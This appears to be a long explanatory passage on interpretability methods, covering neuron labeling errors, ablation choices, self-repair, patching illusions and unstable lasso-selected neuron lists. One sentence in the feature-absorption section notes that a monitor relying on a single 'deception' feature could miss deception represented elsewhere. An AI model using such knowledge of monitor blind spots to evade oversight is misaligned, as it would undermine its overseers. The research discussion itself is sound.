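Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is no evidence that the neuron is special.

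Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each dataset covers only a small part of English, and the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, some annotators see patterns easily. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

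The result for random directions may not apply to feed-forward neurons. As Elhage and colleagues explain, a feed-forward block applies a fixed function to each neuron separately. This encourages concepts to line up with neurons, but not with the coordinates of a token's vector. The warning about relying on one dataset applies to both. Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. For 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, with higher activation in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

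A neuron's top examples also mislead within a single dataset, because they leave out its weaker activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a whole feed-forward block. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features when judged by their strongest activations, but they scored noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activations.

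### Rare concepts and false alarms

Precision and recall measure how well a label fits a neuron. A neuron counts as firing when its activation passes a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of its firings that occur on the labeled concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires.

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and on 1% of the others. In a million tokens:

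1. The concept occurs 1,000 times, and the neuron fires on 900 of them.
2. The other 999,000 tokens cause 9,990 firings.
3. Precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%.

A neuron can have a recall of 90% and an AUROC of about 0.95 even when its label is wrong for 11 of every 12 firings. If the neuron is most active on the labeled concept, its top ten examples will still all fit the label.

In general, if the concept makes up a share b of all tokens, and the neuron fires on a share r of the concept's tokens and a share f of the others,

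precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Many studies test neurons on balanced data, where half the examples contain the concept. With b = 0.5, the same neuron has a precision of 99%. Balanced data are convenient because a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain the concept only about once. Researchers can still use them to estimate r and f, as long as they put the concept's real frequency into the formula. At that frequency, the neuron would have to fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tokens without the concept to reach even 50% precision.

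In an extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neurons that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. These neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated each one most almost never contained its phrase. The neurons separated the test examples well without being about the phrases at all.

### Testing GPT-4's explanations

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

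In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation.

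The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their explanations (recall), and 50% of the text they fired on matched the explanations (precision). The paper swaps these two names because it treats the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The harmonic mean of the two, F1, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about Philadelphia.

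The explanations clearly contained some information, but those that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to be better. Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. The scoring used only ten passages, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never mention 2001, so the explanation can get a perfect score.

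The 50% precision could be too low or too high. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which lowers the precision of a neuron that responds strongly to its concept and faintly to other things. But many of their test sentences were written to fit the explanation, so precision on ordinary text could be lower.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way their explanations describe. For example, if certain neurons encode the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran this test for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations and scores, by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept in the test prompts, and at random.

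GPT-4's choices generally did no better than random ones, though they did somewhat better for numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better. In the first layer, copying the best 20% of them produced 80% of the effect of copying the whole layer. The comparison favored the activation method because it used data on how neurons behaved on the test prompts. Still, the result shows that some neurons had an effect and that the explanations were not enough to identify them. Huang and his coauthors found no task in which copying a single neuron changed the answer.

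### Which measures can detect a bad label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures used to score neuron labels. If a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, a good measure should score the label "pets" above both "animals", which is too broad, and "dogs", which is too narrow. But "animals" has perfect precision, since every firing is on an animal, and "dogs" has perfect recall, since the neuron fires on every dog.

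Two tests check whether a measure gives lower scores to bad neuron labels. The missing labels test starts from the correct labels for a neuron's concept and randomly removes half of them, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random ones until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments on vision and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

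The table shows the percentage of real neurons whose score dropped, with precision and recall as defined above.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUROC, using activation to predict the concept | 53% | 100% | No |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 88% | 60% | No |
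| Correlation, all examples | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Jaccard overlap | 94% | 100% | Yes |

Only those five of the 18 measures clearly passed. Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron matches a concept perfectly and the concept occurs in 1 of 1,000 tokens. Doubling the number of labeled tokens lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because nearly all tokens are still unlabeled and still don't make the neuron fire. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and Jaccard overlap from 1 to 0.5. For neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except precision passed the extra labels test.

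Correlation fails on "half top, half random" examples, which helps explain why GPT-4's scores were so uninformative, since OpenAI's researchers sampled the same way. AUROC is still useful for its original purpose, measuring how well a neuron ranks cases, but a high AUROC doesn't confirm a label.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, so they also checked which measures gave correct explanations higher scores than wrong ones. They used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity and AUPRC. The researchers have some reservations about cosine similarity because it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

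### Features that split and features with holes

Sparse autoencoders should reduce these problems, but which concepts get their own feature depends on the autoencoder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. One autoencoder had two features for L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if researchers notice it.

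Feature absorption is harder to notice. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but stayed off on "short". The cause is the pressure to use few features at once:

1. "Short" always starts with S, so representing both facts separately takes two active features.
2. The autoencoder can instead add the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short".
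3. It can then leave the general feature off, and reconstruct the activations equally well with one feature instead of two.

Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect, so the feature had absorbed the first-letter information. They also reproduced absorption with artificial data containing four known concepts. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only together with another.

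Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. First letters are especially prone to absorption because every word implies its first letter, so the rates may differ for other concepts. But many concepts that matter for safety have subtypes too. A monitor that relies on one "deception" feature could miss any kind of deception that has its own feature, and reading the top examples for the "deception" feature would not show that anything was missed.

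### Do "reasoning features" detect reasoning?

Labels often describe an abstract idea when a single word would explain the activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates labels from a feature's direction, describes a feature that the public catalog Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token that activated it most was consistently "forever".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem on a larger scale. Other researchers had compared written-out reasoning with ordinary text and called the features that differed most "reasoning features". But such reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "let's". Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that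 most strongly activated each feature.

Inserting the words raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several insertion methods. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and real reasoning reworded so that it should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

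Every feature failed partly because the test is strict. It needs only three counterexamples of each kind to reject a feature, so it might also reject a fairly good feature for something simple, such as days of the week, especially if absorption keeps that feature from firing on some examples. The result is still strong evidence that these features aren't clean detectors of reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out features that mix cue words with aspects of reasoning, or information about reasoning spread over many features.

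### The case for features

Some of these failures may come from training autoencoders on one token at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained them on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They tested features for backtracking on passages that backtrack without cue words such as "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The best new version detected 66% of these passages, and two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. The researchers had fixed the features and thresholds before the test, so selection doesn't explain the gap.

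They tested five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking. On the original passages, which included the cue words, a token-level autoencoder did best. The new method also doubled the share of features judged to represent a high-level concept, from 17.2% to 34.8%. That judgment relied on passages that strongly activated the features, so it has some of the weaknesses of top examples.

Features also have a clear advantage for very specific concepts. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of two-word phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. For neurons, it almost never did. They also found that when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

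Many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, over half of all feature activations came from features whose input and output directions nearly matched those of one neuron. On a standard set of classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in every model tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should first explain as much as they can with neurons, and that any new method for learning features should report a comparison with them.

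## What does switching neurons off show, and how can it mislead?

A neuron can have an accurate label and still not affect what the chatbot writes. Ablation, or switching the neuron off, is the most direct test of whether it does, but the result depends heavily on how researchers change the neuron and how the rest of the network responds.

### Why prediction doesn't settle causation

Suppose two of the apology neurons, A and B, have identical activations on every real message, so they predict apologies equally well. Later layers might use only A or only B, and the chatbot would write the same replies either way. Switching off A would stop the apologies if later layers use A, but change nothing if they use B. Collecting more real messages wouldn't show which neuron they use, because A and B never differ on them.

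Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turn this problem into a general result. Let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the answer, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activations. To a first approximation, the intervention changes the output by

effect = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

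The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output rises as each activation increases. Guo and colleagues prove that if the activations never vary along some direction in the data, and the average change points even partly in that direction, then the data are compatible with any value of this effect, positive or negative.

The proof matters less for large, varied datasets, which leave fewer directions uncovered. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven, so nearly all of a typical change fell outside the directions the prompts covered. But even a large dataset provides little information about two neurons that almost always move together.

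Researchers who have the model's weights can compute the gradient instead of guessing it from correlations. Guo and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoder features in four models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They predicted the effect of ablating each feature in two ways, from the gradient and from a probe that related the feature's activation to the output. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

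The probe did worse than chance partly because of how it was scored. It used only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation removed the feature at almost every token. If a feature was never active at the last token, the probe predicted no effect, and the researchers counted that as a miss. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects overall. The gradient's success is therefore more informative than how far it outperformed the probe.

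One example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, shows that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. A standard ranking put one feature first for questions about countries' languages, but ablating it barely changed the probability that Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

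Choosing neurons for ablation by their gradients takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network covers all of them. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, so the ablation itself is still necessary. When researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

### One neuron, four ablations

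Suppose an apology neuron has an activation of 3.1 before every needless apology and 2.9 before every normal reply, so it varies by only 0.1 around an average of about 3. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply.

| Ablation | New activation | Change in logit before an apology | Change in logit before a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
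| Zero | 0 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| Mean | 3.0, the average over messages | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Resample | 2.9 or 3.1, copied from a random message | −0.2 or 0 | 0 or +0.2 |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the chatbot's predictions least, here about 3.0 | About −0.1 | About +0.1 |

Before an apology, zero ablation cuts the odds of "Sorry" by a factor of 22, while mean ablation cuts them by about 10%, so the neuron looks vital in one test and idle in the other. Both results are correct, because the neuron adds a nearly constant three points that the rest of the network depends on but hardly distinguishes one message from another. To test the claim that the neuron makes the chatbot apologize to some customers and not others, researchers need to remove its variation and keep its usual level, as mean ablation does.

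Mean ablation can fail too. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the messages and 6 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 3, a value that never occurs. Resampling uses only real values, but it may insert a signal from a different message.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt a model. It can delete information about the input, which is what researchers want to measure, or it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. That constant carries no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

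They measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the damage that the usual methods measured came from spoofing. The components were whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), so the ratios may differ for single neurons.

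Optimal ablation can also bias the result. On a task where most answers are the same, the best constant could push the model towards the common answer and make the component look less important than it is. Researchers who report both zero and mean ablation at least show whether their conclusion depends on which one they use.

### Is it the behavior, or general damage?

An ablation can reduce needless apologies by breaking the chatbot. Later layers learned to work with certain combinations of activations, and setting a neuron to zero may give them a combination that never occurred in training. If the chatbot then starts to ramble, it will apologize less, and the 20 neurons will look like apology neurons. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in this way.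 Its method had to keep more components to preserve performance when it used zero ablation, so some may have seemed necessary only because zeroing them was disruptive.

The most direct check is to measure something that switching off the neurons should not change. The company could test whether the chatbot still answers questions about opening hours and still apologizes when a parcel really is late. It could also measure the loss on ordinary text and read a sample of replies, since a chatbot can pass a multiple-choice test while writing badly.

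Changing the activation in steps gives more information than switching it off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, pair each prompt with a near-identical one that calls for the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a + k(a′ − a)

At k = 0 the neuron's activation doesn't change, and at k = 1 it takes the value from the paired prompt. Values of k between 0 and 1 keep it within the range the two prompts produce. In the invented example, swapping an apology message's activation for a normal one's moves it from 3.1 to 2.9. Zero ablation moves it to 0, which is a dose of k = 15.5. For a normal message the dose is −14.5, so zeroing moves the neuron in the opposite direction from the swap. If apologies become less frequent only at such extreme doses, general damage is the more likely explanation.

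Ahmad and colleagues used this method on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Setting one or two feed-forward neurons to their partner's values removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict over the wrong one. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron was enough. This is good evidence for a causal claim about very few neurons, since no neuron took a value outside its normal range. But the rest of the network still accounts for nearly half of the effect, and the experiment covered only one task with a one-word answer.

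### When the network makes up for the loss

Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, because later layers can compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred word. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the word's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

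The calculation compares a component's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with the change in that logit after ablation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then the rest of the network has offset 0.3 of the expected 0.5 drop, or 60%.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found self-repair after switching off single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and very uneven. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head at one token and not at all at the next, and sometimes the correct word ended up with a higher score than before. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to their results.

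Some of the repair comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the token's vector by the vector's overall size. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector shorter, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M could even raise the score of a word that the head had been promoting.

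The best-known example comes from the sentences about Mary and John, where three heads in GPT-2 small do much of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads, already identified as backups, compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

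To find backups, they ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already ablated, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads first, matched for the damage they caused, the AUROC fell to 0.40.

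The test favors the method somewhat, because researchers had found the backups by removing the same three heads and seeing which others responded. Gong and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they removed the main heads but held the newly found backups at their original outputs. The right name's lead in the model's output fell sharply. The apology researchers could similarly switch off their 20 neurons and repeat the search to see which other neurons then matter more.

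Researchers disagree about whether the network switches to a backup. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that some components have been counteracting the main neurons' signal all along, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then jump, whereas the contribution of a component that was always counteracting the signal should change in proportion to the dose. They fitted straight lines at three doses, which predicted the effects at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those counteracted the main neurons.

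The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, but the researchers chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so the sample may not be typical. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a smooth curve could have fitted about as well.

Other work supports the idea that opposition is normal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even without ablation. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, while removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer push in the direction of what was removed. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, and GPT-2 small has the best-documented backups, so layer-by-layer correction can't be the whole explanation.

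Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier text and removed them one at a time. Backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

Most of this evidence concerns heads and whole layers, and self-repair may be weaker or stronger for small sets of neurons. But self-repair is common enough that an ablation with little effect does not rule out a role for the neurons. The fall from 40% to 31% in the apology study may also understate what the 20 neurons normally do.

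### Changing a direction that the network doesn't use

Researchers often intervene on a direction that mixes several neurons instead of on the neurons themselves. In subspace patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy only the part of the activations along that direction from one run to the other. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the output as expected through a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

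Their example is a network with three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it does not depend on the first. The table shows the effect of running the network on input 1 and patching in the value along the direction "first plus second unit" from a run on input 5.

| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the patch |
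|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (not connected to the output) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second unit (normally always 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third unit (does all the work) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The sum of the first two units is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. Patching raises the sum by 4 and splits the increase equally, so the second unit goes from 0 to 2 and the output becomes 5. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, but the patch looks completely successful, as if the direction did. The patch works because the first unit differs between the runs and the second unit affects the output.

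Copying the first two units separately would have left the output at 1, because the second unit is 0 in both runs. This form of the illusion therefore doesn't arise when researchers copy whole neurons. It can arise when they copy directions that mix neurons, including probe directions and sparse autoencoder features.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar case in a real model, GPT-2 small, where Makelov and colleagues had identified a direction in one feed-forward block as illusory. Patching that direction reduced the model's lead for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the block's entire output, which includes the direction, increased the lead by 8%.

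Comparing a direction with the whole block is useful but not decisive. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. Checking for abnormally large activations isn't decisive either, because the patch is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs. Makelov and colleagues also suggest removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeating the patch. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, and the effect disappears. A surviving effect would have been evidence that the direction was genuine.

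In a published reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That seems right for some purposes. An engineer who wants to steer a model may not care whether the model ever uses the route on its own, as long as the steering works reliably. But a successful patch alone can't support a claim about how the model normally produces a behavior.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

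The average effect of switching neurons off can hide opposite effects on different messages. If needless apologies fall from 400 to 310 across 1,000 messages (40% to 31%), it could be that 90 messages no longer get one and nothing else changes. It could also be that 250 no longer get one and 160 others now do, in which case the neurons don't simply cause apologies. An average effect of zero can likewise hide large effects that cancel out.

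*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the sentences about Mary and John in general because its effect was averaged over both orders of the names. It was involved only when the two names first appeared in one particular order. In the second, researchers used steering, which adds a direction to the activations to encourage a behavior. The average response increased smoothly with the strength of the steering, but a significant fraction of the examples moved in the opposite direction.

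The note recommends reporting the variance of the effect along with its average. For the apology study, a table of how many messages changed in each direction would be clearer. Looking for the kind of message that responds differently is another search, so its result also needs to be checked on new messages.

### Do the neurons belong to one task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied the unrelated-task check to circuits, which are sets of units that are supposed to carry out a task. They studied circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, across six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, science questions and completing sentences with the right name.

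For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's units with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made this list for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units, and once with single neurons. Then they asked two questions:

- **Consistency:** how much of each example's own list does the task's circuit cover?
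- **Specificity:** how much more accuracy does a task lose when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks?

| Units | Ranking method | Median consistency | Specificity, zero ablation | Specificity, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
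| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating the circuit for addition hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions did. Yet for most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, which is the usual test. Passing this test therefore didn't show that a circuit was specific to its task.

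Neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the task's own neurons were only a small share of those the ranking selected for any one example. That share depends partly on the cutoff, because a neuron selected for 40% of examples didn't count as part of the circuit. Even so, the result weakens the case for naming a short, fixed list of neurons for a task.

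The effects were also only partly specific to each task. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons or sparse autoencoder features removed 55% to 72% of the accuracy on three of the tasks. Ablating those of another task removed roughly 26% to 31%, so a good part of the damage was general. Ablating the neurons for completing sentences with the right name had no effect on accuracy at that task. Features were no more specific than neurons and only slightly more consistent.

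The main findings held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation, which replaced each activation with its average over altered versions of the prompts. For neurons, the correlation between accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Specificity was somewhat higher with mean ablation, as one would expect if zeroing causes more general damage.

The choice of ranking method mattered more. For the same model and task, EAP-IG and RelP selected sets of neurons with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16, but ablating either set did about the same damage.

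## Are these the neurons, or one of many equally good sets?

In Li and Subramani's experiment, ablating two mostly different sets of neurons did the same damage. When that happens, at most one of the sets can be *the* neurons behind the task, and possibly neither is. Likewise, the 20 apology neurons might pass every test so far and still be an arbitrary choice among millions of sets that would also have passed.

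### How a penalty produces a short list

Many neuron lists come from a probe with an L1 penalty, which statisticians call the lasso. It chooses the weights w that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where m is the number of neurons and λ is the strength of the penalty. Every unit of weight costs λ, including the first, so a neuron stays at exactly zero unless giving it weight lowers the error by more than λ per unit. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method partly because a model with few variables is easier to interpret.

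The length of the list is partly the researcher's choice, since a higher λ gives a shorter list. It also depends on the amount of data. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, point out that the lasso can't select more variables than there are examples. With 200 examples, it would return at most 200 neurons, even if 50,000 carried the information.

An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. Small weights then add almost nothing to the penalty, so nearly every neuron gets a nonzero weight. The two penalties also differ when neurons are duplicates. Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair.

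| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (÷ λ) | L2 penalty (÷ λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If neurons A and B are identical, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly between them. The L1 penalty is the same for every split, so there is no unique solution. Real neurons are never quite identical, and if A fits the labels slightly better in this sample, moving weight from B to A lowers the error without raising the L1 penalty. B's weight then goes to zero, and B drops off the list of selected neurons. In another sample, A might be dropped instead. Zou and Hastie write that the lasso "does not care which one is selected".

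In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) studied a simple case with two equally good, nearly noise-free copies of a hidden signal. They proved that the lasso tends to pick either copy with equal probability, then adds a different useful variable before the second copy.

Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, uses both penalties:

prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of w²)

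The elastic net's L1 penalty still sets many weights to zero, while its L2 penalty pulls the weights of correlated neurons together, so they tend to enter or leave the list as a group. Zou and Hastie tested this on simulated data with 40 variables, of which 15 mattered, in three groups of five near-copies. The elastic net typically kept 16 variables and the lasso 11, so the lasso typically dropped at least four that mattered. The elastic net would give neuron researchers a more complete list, but it still selects neurons because they help predict the behavior, whether or not the model uses them.

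### Nearly ten million lists

Suppose 50 neurons predict needless apologies and fall into ten groups of five. The five neurons in a group are interchangeable, and each group adds information the others lack. A lasso that keeps one neuron per group could return any of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 lists, all equally accurate.

If the researchers repeat the search on new messages, the second run has a one in five chance of picking the same neuron from any given group, so the two lists of ten will share about two neurons. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in at least one list, is 2 / (10 + 10 − 2) = 0.11.

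Switching to an L2 probe and keeping its ten largest weights wouldn't recover the lasso's list either. If some groups matter more than others, the top ten would be all the members of the two strongest groups, and only two of them would be on the lasso's list. When neurons have duplicates, we should expect little overlap between an L1 list and an L2 list.

Neurons in real groups are imperfectly correlated. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so swapping one for the other may well reduce accuracy somewhat.

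### What a stability score can tell you

Researchers rarely have a second dataset, so they imitate one with the bootstrap. They draw n examples at random with replacement from the original n, which repeats some and leaves out about 37%. They rerun the whole search on each resample and average the Jaccard overlap across all pairs of the resulting neuron lists. For the hallucination neurons, Cavus and colleagues got averages between 0.45 and 0.69.

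The number needs some context, because long lists overlap by chance. Two random halves of a network have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, while two random lists of ten from 348,160 neurons will almost never share a single one. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014), a paper on medical prediction, uses a consistency index that corrects for this:

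(r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k))

Here r is the number of shared neurons, k the length of each list and d the number of neurons in the network. The index averages zero for random lists and equals 1 for identical ones. The two apology lists score 0.20, so they overlap far more than expected by chance, even though eight in ten neurons on each list are missing from the other.

A low score can mean that the neurons have duplicates, but it can also have other causes, such as too little data. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B on subsets of 378 programming problems and compared the top 1% of feed-forward neurons with the top 1% from the full set. The overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300, though the last figure is inflated because those 300 problems make up most of the full set. If overlap between independent samples keeps rising towards 1 as the data grow, the disagreement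 was mostly noise. If it levels off well below 1, duplicates become more likely.

Neuron lists can also vary between datasets because the model uses different mechanisms on them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with three names instead of two. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

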